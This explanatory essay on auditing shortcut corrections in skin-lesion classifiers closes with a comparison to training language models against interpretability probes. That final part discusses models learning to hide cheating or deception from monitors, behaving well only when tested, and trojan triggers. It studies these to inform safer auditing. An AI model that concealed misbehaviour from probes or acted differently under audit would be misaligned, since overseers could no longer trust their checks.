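| PAD-UFES-20, smartphone | Ink like that in training | Better |
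| Derm7pt, ordinary camera | Rare dark corners, different rulers | Better only with strong training bias |
| Derm7pt, dermoscopic | Rare dark corners, different rulers | No improvement |

Gains were clearest on images whose artifacts resembled those in the training data. The researchers infer that the networks learned to ignore the known artifacts but did not learn to prefer clinically meaningful features. The results fit this inference but support it only indirectly. They come from only four test sets, and the researchers did not measure the use of any clinical feature.

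NoiseCrop had helped on the ISIC images, but the network with both corrections did worse on three of the four outside sets. The researchers doubt that the random background itself was the cause, because it had caused no such problem on the ISIC images. They think it more plausible that the networks had been using other cues in the background, which NoiseCrop removed. If so, correcting seven artifacts had left other cues in use. This would not show that the correction had increased the network's reliance on those cues, which would require measuring that reliance before and after the correction.

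### Two shortcuts at once

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, deliberately put two shortcuts into the same ISIC images. One went with malignant lesions and the other with benign ones. Their correction does not require labels for the artifacts in the main training set:

1. Train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the added shortcuts, usually 20% of the data.
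2. Train a "student" network on the remaining images, which contain the shortcuts.
3. Attach small classifiers to the intermediate layers of both networks, and penalize the student when its classifiers' predictions differ from the teacher's.

The total loss is the student's prediction error plus Σᵢ D(pᵢ, qᵢ). Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probability distributions that the student and the teacher predict at layer i, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

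With a single shortcut, Boland and colleagues compared the detection rate for malignant lesions when the shortcut matched its role in training and when it did not. For a small square in a fixed position that always went with one diagnosis, the difference fell from 78 percentage points to 3. For faint noise across the image, it fell from 100 to 7. A clean reference model trained without the noise still had a difference of 41 points, so such differences do not come entirely from learned shortcuts.

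With two shortcuts, the student outperformed Group DRO and Just Train Twice at every strength of correlation, and in most cases it was competitive with the clean model. This is encouraging because the correction does not target one shortcut at a time. But the experiment could not show whether reliance moves from one shortcut to the other, because the teacher was trained on neither and so discouraged both. Boland and colleagues did not test correcting one shortcut while leaving the other in place.

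The teacher can also pass on its own shortcuts. It was trained on ISIC images without the added squares and noise, but these images may still have contained rulers, hair and dark corners that predicted the diagnosis. If the teacher relied on any of these, the penalty would encourage the student to do the same.

### Finding where the reliance went

For artifacts that an auditor can add or erase, it is best to run insertion tests for all of them on both the original and the corrected classifier and compare the mean absolute logit changes. If the ruler's effect is the same before and after a correction for patches, any new errors on images with rulers occur because the correction removed a patch effect that had offset the ruler's. If the ruler's effect has grown but the overall scale of the logits has not, reliance has moved to rulers. The omitted-variable formula is a reason to start with the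 artifacts that most often accompany the corrected one in images with the same diagnosis.

Alavi turns this into a loop that tests a list of possible edits, corrects for those that matter and then tests the new network again. An edit counts only if it changes the logit more than harmless edits such as mirroring the image do. In one run with the bird photographs, the procedure identified the watermark only when it retested the network after correcting for the background. Alavi also offers a certificate that bounds the error rate under the tested edits, but no such loop can find a shortcut missing from its list.

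Some features, such as the patient's age or the asymmetry of a lesion, cannot be pasted into an image. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues tested such features statistically in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021), by checking whether a feature and the classifier's output were still related among images with the same diagnosis. Without this restriction, nearly every feature that predicts the diagnosis would be related to an accurate classifier's output, even if the classifier didn't use it.

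Their simplest test works as follows:

1. For each diagnosis, subtract the average value of the feature from each image's value. Do the same for the classifier's output.
2. Calculate how much of the remaining variance in the output the feature explains.
3. Shuffle the values 1,000 times and repeat the calculation. The relationship is significant if the real result is higher than 99% of the shuffled ones.

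This test detects only linear relationships, so Reimers and colleagues added two tests that can detect nonlinear ones. They counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests gave a positive result. As a check, they included four features that should be almost irrelevant, such as the angle of the lesion in the image. This rule counted them as used in only 2 of 92 cases.

The main experiment covered the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to score melanomas by their asymmetry, border, color and dermoscopic structures (small patterns such as streaks and globules). The researchers calculated the first three from the images. For example, they measured the border with 4πA/P², where A is the lesion's area and P its perimeter. This value is 1 for a circle and lower for irregular shapes. They tested 15 networks, each trained to recognize either melanoma or seborrheic keratosis (a harmless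 growth), and the eight outputs of a larger classifier. The table shows how many of these used each feature, according to the vote.

| Feature | Melanoma networks (9) | Keratosis networks (6) | Outputs of the larger classifier (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Color | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Colored patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
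| Skin color | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The counts for dermoscopic structures come from the paper's detailed results, and its text gives slightly higher counts. All nine melanoma networks used asymmetry and the border, but all nine also used colored patches, so a network that uses medically relevant features can still use artifacts.

A significant result is still weaker evidence than an insertion test. More than 9,000 of the 10,000 images in the patch test came from the study of moles in children. If larger patches happened to appear beside moles that are easier to recognize, the network's output would be related to patch size even if the network ignored patches. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap in this way, which their theory does not allow for.

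They tested only uncorrected classifiers, but an auditor could apply the same method before and after a correction. The amount of variance that each feature explains would be more informative than whether the feature is significant, because a feature can remain significant while its influence doubles. If a correction for patches worked as intended, patches should explain less of the variance, and asymmetry and the border might explain more. If skin color or age explained more instead, the auditor would have a specific sign of displaced reliance to investigate. This comparison could also test more directly whether the networks in the 2022 study had failed to start relying on clinical features.

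## What test separates removal from hiding?

To tell removal from hiding, an auditor has to measure something that the correction did not optimize. The most direct choice is an insertion test, which adds the artifact to images and checks whether the diagnosis changes. This test can mislead on its own, because any foreign object might change the diagnosis as often as the artifact does, and a classifier that gives every lesion the same answer passes. The procedure below guards against these errors and several others.

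### The procedure

1. Before correcting the classifier, write down the tests, the images and the results that will count as a pass. This stops a developer from running ten tests and reporting the two that improved.
2. Keep some of these audits out of training, tuning and model selection. Otherwise a good score may show only that the developer optimized that score.
3. Insert the artifact into images of both classes, and erase it wherever it already occurs. A test on benign lesions alone can pass a classifier that still misses melanomas with patches.
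4. Do the same with artifacts that the correction did not target, so as not to mistake displacement for removal.
5. Run every test on the uncorrected classifier and on a clean reference model too. The first shows how much reliance there was to remove. The second shows how much of the remaining effect comes from unfamiliar images and not from the old shortcut.
6. Repeat each edit as a sham edit, a change of equal size and contrast that has no link to any diagnosis. This prevents the auditor from blaming the artifact for flips that any object would cause.
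7. Finish with images from another clinic. All the images from one source may share a cue that none of the edits changes, so a pass at home may not carry over.

Throughout, the auditor should also record accuracy on unedited images for each diagnosis, to catch a classifier that has stopped responding to lesions.

### Rules fixed in advance

Choosing between versions of a correction can by itself invalidate an audit. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions, each with a true flip rate of 10%, and keeps the one with the fewest flips on 100 test images. If the versions err independently, the chosen one will typically show a flip rate of about 5% on those images. Selection alone has halved the measured reliance, and only a test on fresh images would reveal that the true rate is still 10%.

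Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, wrote each pass rule into the code before the run that tested it. For one rule, the program also printed a digital fingerprint beforehand, which would expose any later change to the rule. Their audit concerns features of the lesion, not artifacts. It generates skin images, strengthens one feature (such as pigmentation) and records the change in a classifier's melanoma logit.

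The audit failed its first rule when Rahman and colleagues tested it on a positive control, a classifier meant to rely mainly on the blue-whitish veil, a hazy area seen in some melanomas. The audit did not identify the veil as the strongest influence in any of four settings. This was mostly the control's fault. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil score of at least 0.5, so the "high" and "low" training groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The team then built new controls from pairs of images that differed in one feature and closely matched in the others. The audit identified the intended feature in all 16 of these controls, and TCAV identified it in 11.

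An artifact audit also needs a positive control, which is a classifier known to rely on the artifact. If the test misses that reliance, passing it is not good evidence that a corrected classifier is free of it. The uncorrected classifier can be the control if an insertion test has already shown that it relies on the artifact. A developer can also train a control on images with patches pasted onto randomly chosen benign lesions, so that the patches aren't associated with any particular feature of those lesions.

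### Sham edits and control classifiers

A sham edit has to disturb the image as much as the real edit does. Alavi first compared edits such as background swaps with slight changes in brightness and a light blur. In that comparison, 10 of 30 placebo edits, which replaced a background with another of the same type or made a similarly irrelevant change, appeared to matter. So did 9 of 28 edits to shortcuts that Alavi had already corrected, which means an auditor would have reported remaining reliance in about a third of these repeat tests. When Alavi used placebo edits as the comparison instead, both numbers fell to zero.

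When the test adds a colored patch, the sham could be a shape with the same area, contrast and position, but with a color and outline that do not occur in the training images. If the shape looks too much like a patch, the classifier may respond to it as one, and subtracting its effect would hide real reliance. When the test erases a patch, the sham is artificial skin placed over an equally large area of ordinary skin.

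The clean reference model helps check the sham. If its training images contained no patches, they included no melanomas with patches, and neither did those of a classifier trained with patches on benign lesions only. The patch and the sham should then flip similar numbers of the reference model's diagnoses. If the patch flips more, the auditor should use that difference as the baseline and check whether the corrected classifier shows a larger one.

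As another control, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses. These classifiers could not have learned what a melanoma looks like, yet a standard significance test showed a positive effect in 13% of the combinations examined. The test counted every generated image as separate evidence, even though many of the images were used on the same network. Retraining the real melanoma classifiers with a new random seed shifted the pigmentation effect by about 0.7 logits, as much as the margin of error for a single network. An auditor should therefore repeat the correction with several seeds before crediting the method.

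The shuffled classifiers also exposed a problem of scale. The first one seemed almost unaffected by the edits, with a largest effect only 2% of the typical value for melanoma classifiers. But its logits barely varied from image to image. Relative to that variation, its largest effect was 47% of the typical value, well above the 25% limit. The same correction for scale matters when comparing a classifier before and after a correction:

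standardized effect = mean logit change / standard deviation of the logit difference on unedited images.

A correction that halves every logit also halves the patch's effect on the logit, but it changes no diagnosis at a threshold of 0.5. The standardized effect stays the same, as it should.

### Which results support which verdict

In this table, "effect" means the standardized effect or the flip rate, minus the sham's value. "Clean level" means the effect in the clean reference model.

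| Audit signal | Effect of the corrected artifact | Effects of other artifacts | Accuracy on unedited images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls to the clean level | Unchanged | Holds | Removal, for the artifacts tested |
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Holds | Hiding |
| Falls | Falls partway | Unchanged | Holds | Partial removal; the signal may overstate it |
| Falls | Falls to the clean level | One or more grow | Holds | Displacement |
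| Falls | Falls to zero | Fall to zero | Collapses | Damaged classifier |
| Unchanged | Falls to the clean level | Unchanged | Holds | Removal; the signal was measuring something else |
| Falls | Falls for erasure but not for insertion | Unchanged | Holds | Not removal, unless the clean model reacts just as strongly |
| Falls | Too uncertain to compare | Any | Holds | No verdict |

For displacement, the standardized logit effect is the better measure. Flip rates for rulers can rise simply because patches no longer outweigh them.

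Results from another clinic can strengthen or weaken a verdict, but an accuracy drop there can have many causes. One of Rahman and colleagues' classifiers had an AUC of 83.3 on images from the collection it was trained on and 67.3 on ISIC 2020. That classifier had not been corrected, so a drop this large can occur without a correction. The auditor should compare the corrected classifier's drop with the uncorrected one's, and repeat the insertion test on the new images.

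Findings about what a classifier uses may not transfer either. Stronger pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on HAM10000. Signs of regression, where part of a lesion has faded, raised the logit on average in the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers but clearly in only one of the HAM10000 classifiers.

### An example with 200 malignant images

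Suppose the corrected classifier detects all 200 malignant lesions in an audit set. Pasting in a patch flips 24 predictions (12%) to benign, and a sham edit flips 9 (4.5%). The excess is 15 images, or 7.5 percentage points.

Both edits use the same 200 lesions, so the uncertainty depends on how many flip under both. Assume that 6 do. Then b = 18 lesions flip only with the patch and c = 3 flip only with the sham. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 21. If patch and sham were equally disruptive, each of the 21 would be equally likely to fall on either side. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

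p = 2 × P(3 or fewer out of 21) = 2 × 1,562 / 2²¹ ≈ 0.0015.

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the excess is

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = 0.075 ± 0.044,

where N is 200. The overlap changes the precision but not the excess:

| Lesions that flip under both edits | Only patch | Only sham | p-value | Excess, 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 9 | 0.014 | 2.0 to 13.0 |
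| 6 | 18 | 3 | 0.0015 | 3.1 to 11.9 |
| 9 | 15 | 0 | 0.00006 | 3.8 to 11.2 |

In all three cases, patches affect this classifier more than shams do. Whether the correction hid the reliance or removed most of it depends on how large that difference was before the correction. If it was 60 points, the correction removed about seven-eighths of it. If it was 8 points, the correction changed almost nothing, even if the heatmap now looks good.

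A nonsignificant result would not prove removal, because the test may have been too small. It is safer to set the largest acceptable excess beforehand, such as 2 points, and pass the classifier only if the whole interval lies below it. With flips as frequent as in the example, narrowing the margin from 4.4 points to 1 would take about 3,800 malignant images, but ISIC 2020 contains only 584 melanomas.

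### A certificate for the error rate

Alavi's certificate turns flip rates into a guarantee. It rests on a simple observation: if an edit leaves the correct diagnosis unchanged, the classifier can be wrong afterward only if it was already wrong or if the edit changed its answer. For one type of edit, the certificate says that with confidence 1 − α,

error ≤ ê + ε₁ + (Γ̂ + ε₂) / (1 − δ̄).

- ê is the error rate on n₁ labeled, unedited images.
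- ε₁ = √(ln(3/α) / (2n₁)) allows for the chance that this sample was unusually easy.
- Γ̂ is the flip rate on n₂ edited images that passed a check, such as a program that rejects damaged lesions.
- ε₂ is the same allowance for the edited sample, with n₂ in place of n₁.
- δ̄ is an upper bound on the share of bad edits among those that passed, meaning edits that altered the lesion so that its label no longer fits. It comes from a separate audit in which someone judges a random sample of edits.

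Dividing by 1 − δ̄ is necessary because bad edits can lower the flip rate. If 5% of the accepted edits are bad and none of them flips the diagnosis, all the flips come from the other 95%. The 3 in the allowances splits the permitted risk of error, α, equally among the three estimates. With several types of edit, the allowance ε₂ grows slightly, δ̄ becomes stricter, and the last term uses the value for the worst type.

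Take 2,000 images in each of the first two samples, 95% confidence, a base error of 0.15, a flip rate of 0.04 and an upper bound of 0.05 on bad edits. Both allowances are √(ln 60 / 4,000) = 0.032, so

error ≤ 0.15 + 0.032 + (0.04 + 0.032) / 0.95 ≈ 0.26.

Without the allowances and the correction for bad edits, the sum would be 0.19. Finding no bad edits in an audit of 80 would be enough to justify the 0.05.

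The bound held in all of Alavi's reported tests, but it was loose. For the bird photographs, the bound was between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured error was at most 1.8%.

The guarantee covers the original images, the validly edited ones and any mixture of the two. It does not cover artifacts outside the tested edits, so a classifier certified for patches may still rely on rulers. Nor does it cover combinations of edits, such as a patch and a ruler in the same image.

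The certificate also gives no guarantee for groups in which the shortcut is reversed, such as melanomas with patches. This is a serious gap for skin images because the error rate is an average over all lesions. A random sample of 2,000 images from ISIC 2020 would contain about 35 melanomas. A flip rate of 0.04 would change 80 diagnoses in that sample, which could include every melanoma the classifier had detected. An auditor can compute the certificate for malignant images alone, but the allowances then grow large. Rahman and colleagues had 85 melanomas in their test set. With that many images per sample and otherwise the same figures, the bound rises to 0.51.

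Two further conditions are easy to break. The samples must not have been used to train the classifier or choose the edits, and the images whose edits pass the check must be typical of the whole population. For example, an auditor who discards every image where the patch touches the lesion will discard large lesions most often, so the certificate no longer applies to them.

### Too few images and unreliable labels

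Real artifacts are often scarce. In the annotations that Rane and colleagues used for ISIC 2019, 184 images have band-aids, so a random tenth of the dataset would contain about 18, not all of them malignant. If erasing the band-aid flipped the prediction for none of those 18, the true flip rate could still be as high as 15%. Inserted artifacts avoid the shortage, but the result depends on how realistic they are.

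A biased validation set distorts the choice among models before testing begins. Delzer and Bender gave their validation images the same bias as their training images, as a hospital's would probably have. On the symmetric version of Squares, the uncorrected network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but only 1.8% of the images in the worst test group. Choosing by validation accuracy would have favored that network.

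Group accuracy was barely more useful, because the rarest groups had only two validation images each. A network that is right half the time on such a group has a one in four chance of getting both images right, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender conclude that this makes model selection inherently unreliable. A developer could fill the rare groups by adding artifacts to validation images, as long as the final audit uses different lesions and different copies of the artifact.

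Labeling also takes time. Wegley and colleagues had three reviewers check the hand-drawn ink masks for ISIC 2019 and two check the dark-corner masks. If each mask took two minutes to draw, all 9,808 would take about 327 hours, not counting review.

Labels that take less work to produce can be badly wrong. When Delzer and Bender clustered heatmaps to find the rare groups in one dataset, only 20% of the images assigned to one group belonged there. In the tissue images, the clusters reflected a black bar in a few pictures instead of the color difference between hospitals.

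Careful annotations of the same dataset may disagree. The labels that Rane and colleagues used include 260 rulers, whereas Wegley and colleagues found 3,445 in the same images. The definitions may differ, but an auditor who trusted the shorter list could paste rulers into images that already have one. The second ruler might barely change the classifier's output, so the classifier would seem not to rely on rulers. For an insertion test, it is therefore worth checking by eye that a few hundred images are free of the artifact. A similar number of labels may be enough for ICON, whose error in simulations leveled off at about 250 images.

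### Retraining the corrected classifier

A classifier can pass all these tests and still be easy to push back into its old behavior. A hospital that fine-tunes it on its own biased images might restore the shortcut without noticing. The following check estimates how easily that could happen:

1. Copy the corrected classifier and the clean reference model.
2. Fine-tune both briefly on the same biased images, with patches on half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones.
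3. Every 20 training steps, measure the excess flip rate on separate malignant images.
4. Compare how many steps each network needs to reach a fixed level, such as 20 points, and repeat with several seeds.

The comparison matters because the clean model will probably learn the shortcut too. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that fine-tuning data can override much of the bias a network learned in pretraining. In one experiment with photographs of celebrities, changing the strength of the spurious correlation from 20% to 30% nearly halved the bias without lowering performance. Biased fine-tuning data can presumably introduce bias too, so if a corrected model starts relying on the shortcut again, that doesn't by itself show that the correction failed.

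If reliance returns faster than in the clean model, this suggests that the corrected network still has features that detect the artifact, but it does not prove that the correction only hid the reliance. In the earlier ruler example, setting the weight w to 0 removes the reliance completely, yet training can restore it by changing only that weight. A clean network that does not encode rulers in its last layer would first have to learn to detect them.

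Alavi's results suggest that a shortcut can depend largely on the last layer. For the bird photographs, the network had already learned useful features from other photographs, and retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In the cat and dog experiment, the network had no such preparation, and the same method reached only 19.0%, compared with about 71% for full retraining.

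A slow return does not prove removal either. A classifier that hides its reliance already fits the biased images, so further training on them may change it very little. Its excess flip rate would be high from the start and stay high, so the check is useful only after a classifier has passed the insertion test. A correction may also have flattened the network's response near the training images, which would slow relearning without removing the effect of a whole patch. If the correction projects out a concept direction, the auditor should let the earlier layers change during fine-tuning, since the artifact could return there in a new direction.

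## Is this like training language models against interpretability tools?

Developers of large language models face a similar problem. Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a network, might reveal whether a model is deceiving its users. Developers could also train the model to lower a tool's reading, much as dermatology researchers penalize heatmaps. Critics object that a developer who does this can no longer use the tool to check the model.

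### The most forbidden technique

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes quotes his argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). A model produces an output X by some method M, and people study M with a tool T. Mowshowitz would train only on X, because people need T to find out when the model misbehaves, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts leads partly to fewer such thoughts and partly to thoughts that are harder to detect. In a lesion classifier, the first outcome would be removing reliance on the shortcut, and the second would be hiding it.

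A calculation with invented numbers shows how a tool stops being evidence. Suppose 30% of corrected classifiers no longer rely on colored patches and 70% hide their reliance. A heatmap test passes 90% of the classifiers without reliance and 30% of those that hide it. The probability that a classifier which passes is free of reliance is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.56.

Passing therefore raises the probability from 30% to 56%. If the developer instead trains every classifier until it passes, both pass rates become 100%, and a pass no longer distinguishes the two kinds. The training may have fixed more than 30% of the classifiers, but only a different test could show that.

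### Direct and indirect pressure

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models and calls the straightforward version of such training "almost definitely a very bad idea", but he thinks researchers should study whether other versions could work. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay from March 2026, is more optimistic. It argues that training on outputs alone doesn't guarantee anything about the process behind them, since a model with bad aims could also produce good outputs. The essay accepts Yudkowsky's point but predicts that some methods will remove a lot of misbehavior with little loss of interpretability.

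Much depends on how the tool's reading enters the training. A developer applies direct pressure by adding the reading to the loss. If a stands for the activations, θ for the network's weights and λ for the strength of the penalty, the weights then change partly according to

λ · (∂T/∂a) · (∂a/∂θ).

The middle factor gives the direction each activation should move to lower the reading. According to the essay, this method will probably fail because a small shift in the activations is usually easier to learn than a change in a complicated behavior.

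Indirect pressure works through a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. With a task reward r, the update for one attempt is proportional to

(r − λT) · ∇ log P(attempt).

Here T only changes how much the attempt counts. The update contains no information about which activations produced T.

The essay gives an example of 32 attempts at a task on which the model can cheat, with a probe that flags 16 of them. If the probe is accurate, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly strengthens honest behavior. But suppose 16 attempts are honest and the probe catches 15 of the 16 cheats. If training eliminates the flagged attempts and keeps the rest in the same proportion, cheating falls from 50% to about 6%. The probe then reads zero because it detects none of the remaining cheating.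 In this example, the training worked well, but the probe is no longer useful as a check.

The outcome could also get worse with further training if undetected cheating receives more reward than honest work. Byrnes added a similar correction to his post. Indirect pressure may not create a concealing behavior, but it can reinforce one that appears by chance.

The company Goodfire tried a version of this in *Features as Rewards*, using small probes as reward signals to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell without unwanted side effects and that the probe could still serve as a monitor. This is encouraging, but people can check factual claims against outside sources much more easily than they can check a model's intentions.

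Critics doubt that the risk is under control. One objection in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion from February 2026, is that the pressure moves into parts of the model that people do not know about or fully understand. This resembles displacement in lesion classifiers. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), a study published the same month by the research organization FAR.AI, reported that training against deception detectors produced both honest models and models that concealed their deception.

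In the comments on the March essay, its author ranks four designs from most to least risky:

1. Gradients flow through the probe.
2. The probe's reading enters only the reward.
3. The reading enters only the reward, and the probe examines a frozen copy of the model, as in Goodfire's work.
4. The part of the model that the probe examines does not learn from the reward at all.

Byrnes bases the last design, his own proposal, on the human brain. People feel compassion for a friend who is suffering far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to a belief. In his account, the reward then changes what the person wants but does not directly change what they believe, so it does not push the belief to become harder to detect. According to the essay, this separation will probably be difficult to build into language models.

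A developer can create a rough equivalent in a lesion classifier by freezing its early layers and training only the later ones. A probe on the frozen layers will detect patches just as well after the correction as before. But like any probe, it measures whether the layers encode patches, not whether the classifier uses that information.

### Where the lesion corrections fall on this scale

The table sorts the corrections by how strongly they push the network to lower an audit signal.

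| Correction | Pressure on the audit signal | Can the same signal test the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation penalty, such as RRR or CDEP | Direct | No |
| RR-ClArC, which penalizes sensitivity to a concept direction | Direct | No |
| LNTL, which trains against artifact heads | Direct, and the heads keep adapting | No |
| Choosing among trained networks by their heatmaps | Indirect | Only in part |
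| Using heatmaps to decide which pixels to repaint | Weak | Partly, if the heatmap did not also select the final network |
| P-ClArC without retraining | None | No, because the projection fixes the result |

LNTL may make more than one interpretability tool less reliable. A penalty on a fixed concept direction trains the network to avoid that direction, but a newly trained probe may still detect the artifact elsewhere in the activations. LNTL keeps training its artifact heads as the activations change, so the shared layers are trained to make each updated head fail. Other probes of the same kind are therefore less independent as checks on the correction than they seem.

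Choosing among networks is milder than training against the heatmap because no network learns from its own heatmap. If a developer trains ten classifiers without using heatmaps, discards those that fail the test and picks one of the others at random, the earlier figure of 56% still applies. The pressure grows if the developer keeps changing the settings after each failure to get a lower reading. Even in the mild case, the developer has already used the test to choose the network, so reporting the same pass as an independent audit would count the evidence twice.

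*CAMEO* uses heatmaps to choose which skin to repaint, so it falls between choosing networks by their heatmaps and not using heatmaps at all. Before repainting, it checks whether each heatmap stays stable when the image changes too slightly for a person to notice, and the result affects how it may use that image. This check can catch unstable heatmaps, but not those that consistently highlight a ruler. The method puts only weak pressure on the new classifier to produce better heatmaps, because retraining does not directly reward them.

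A comment on the March essay proposes something similar for language models. Developers would watch an internal measure of cheating during training and stop when it rises. They would then find and repair the training tasks that allowed the cheating, and resume from an earlier version of the model. The model would get no reward for lowering the measure. It could still come to conceal cheating by chance, and the developers would have no reason to stop if the measure missed it.

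P-ClArC shows that the scale is incomplete. It applies a fixed projection without retraining, so it puts no pressure on the network. Yet sensitivity along the suppressed direction is zero whether or not the correction worked. A tool can therefore lose its value as evidence without any training against it. Before using a measurement as an audit, the developer has to check whether the correction could have changed the measurement without changing the diagnosis.

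### Why held-out audits matter in both cases

The lesion experiments support the worry that training on a measurement can improve the measurement more than the behavior it is meant to track. In *What is Missing?*, the penalized heatmap improved far more than the diagnoses of melanomas with patches, and a heatmap that wasn't penalized showed some of the remaining reliance on the patches. The researchers suggest that similar heatmaps might show which concepts suppress a language model's next word, but they tested only image classifiers.

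A held-out tool also has to differ enough from the one used in training. Two gradient-based heatmap methods can miss the same shortcut, so a good result from the second adds little evidence that the classifier no longer relies on it.

An interpretability tool can help an auditor decide what to insert, even when an insertion test provides the final evidence. Janizek and colleagues looked at the images that most and least activated two concepts in their multimodal model and saw that both concepts corresponded to blue or purple skin markings. This gave them a hypothesis, which they tested with the purple dots described earlier. This worked on a model that produces text, so the lesion case is easy to test partly because of the artifact, not only because the classifier is simple.

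### Why deception is harder to test

A lesion classifier has no aims and no awareness of being audited, so if its reliance on a shortcut is hidden, that is not deliberate deception. It gives an audit image and a patient's photograph the same diagnosis if their pixels are identical.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from animal research to separate kinds of deception. A stick insect's body shape misleads predators. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the last kind, which they call strategic deception, whereas a classifier with a misleading heatmap is closest to the stick insect.

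This difference affects what an auditor can conclude from good behavior. A language model that can recognize a test might behave well only during the test. An auditor of a lesion classifier doesn't have to worry about that, but does have to worry about unrealistic images and untested artifacts.

Deception also has no equivalent of a colored patch that an auditor can add and remove. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. When they told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it give up that identity. They think the instructions may have changed what the model believed, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. With less plausible prompts from a test of honesty, asking Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always made it return to its usual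 identity, so its false statements in that test may have been acting.

Researchers can train a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase, which makes the experiment easier to check. But this may also make the behavior less like the deception that worries people. Smith and colleagues question whether such a model is deceiving anyone or only carrying out a conditioned response.

In *EIS VIII*, Casper (2023) defends comparing deception to planted triggers, or trojans. He argues that, for someone debugging a model, both involve bad behavior that starts with an input developers are unlikely to find. Some trojans use ordinary objects that already appear in the photographs, which makes them quite similar to colored patches. In the comments, Charlie Steiner replies that deception is expected to come from the model's normal reasoning and may develop gradually, with no sudden change for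 a detector to find. An auditor looking for a trojan in a classifier may also know which wrong answer to look for, while what deception looks like is much less clear. Casper agreed with the point about gradual change and added it to his post.

### What the small case can show

Lesion classifiers are worth learning from mainly because an auditor can check whether a correction worked. When a heatmap improves, the auditor can paste a patch into the image and see whether the diagnosis still changes. The experiments also show that reliance can be hidden without any intent, because ordinary training with a penalty can lower a measurement while much of the behavior remains. Developers of language models therefore cannot dismiss the problem by arguing that current models cannot scheme.

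An insertion test works because the artifact is separate from the lesion and the classifier does not respond to being tested. The main reason for caution about the comparison is that the language model case lacks these features. A procedure that verifies that a classifier has stopped relying on patches could fail completely on a model that behaves differently during audits. The lesion results could also make training on internals look worse than it is, because explanation penalties apply pressure directly, while the more promising proposals for language models apply it indirectly.

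Failures in skin lesion classifiers are therefore stronger evidence about language models than successes are. If an interpretability tool's low reading is unreliable after a classifier with no aims is trained against it, there is little reason to trust such a reading by default in a language model. A correction that passes every test on skin images gives much weaker support for using the same method against deception.

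Lesion classifiers could still help settle whether direct pressure hides more reliance than indirect pressure. Researchers could train one group of networks with a heatmap penalty and use heatmaps to select another group from many networks trained without the penalty. They would match the groups on the patch's share of the heatmap and on accuracy for ordinary images, then paste patches onto melanomas. If direct pressure hides more reliance, the patches should flip more diagnoses in the penalized networks than in the selected ones.
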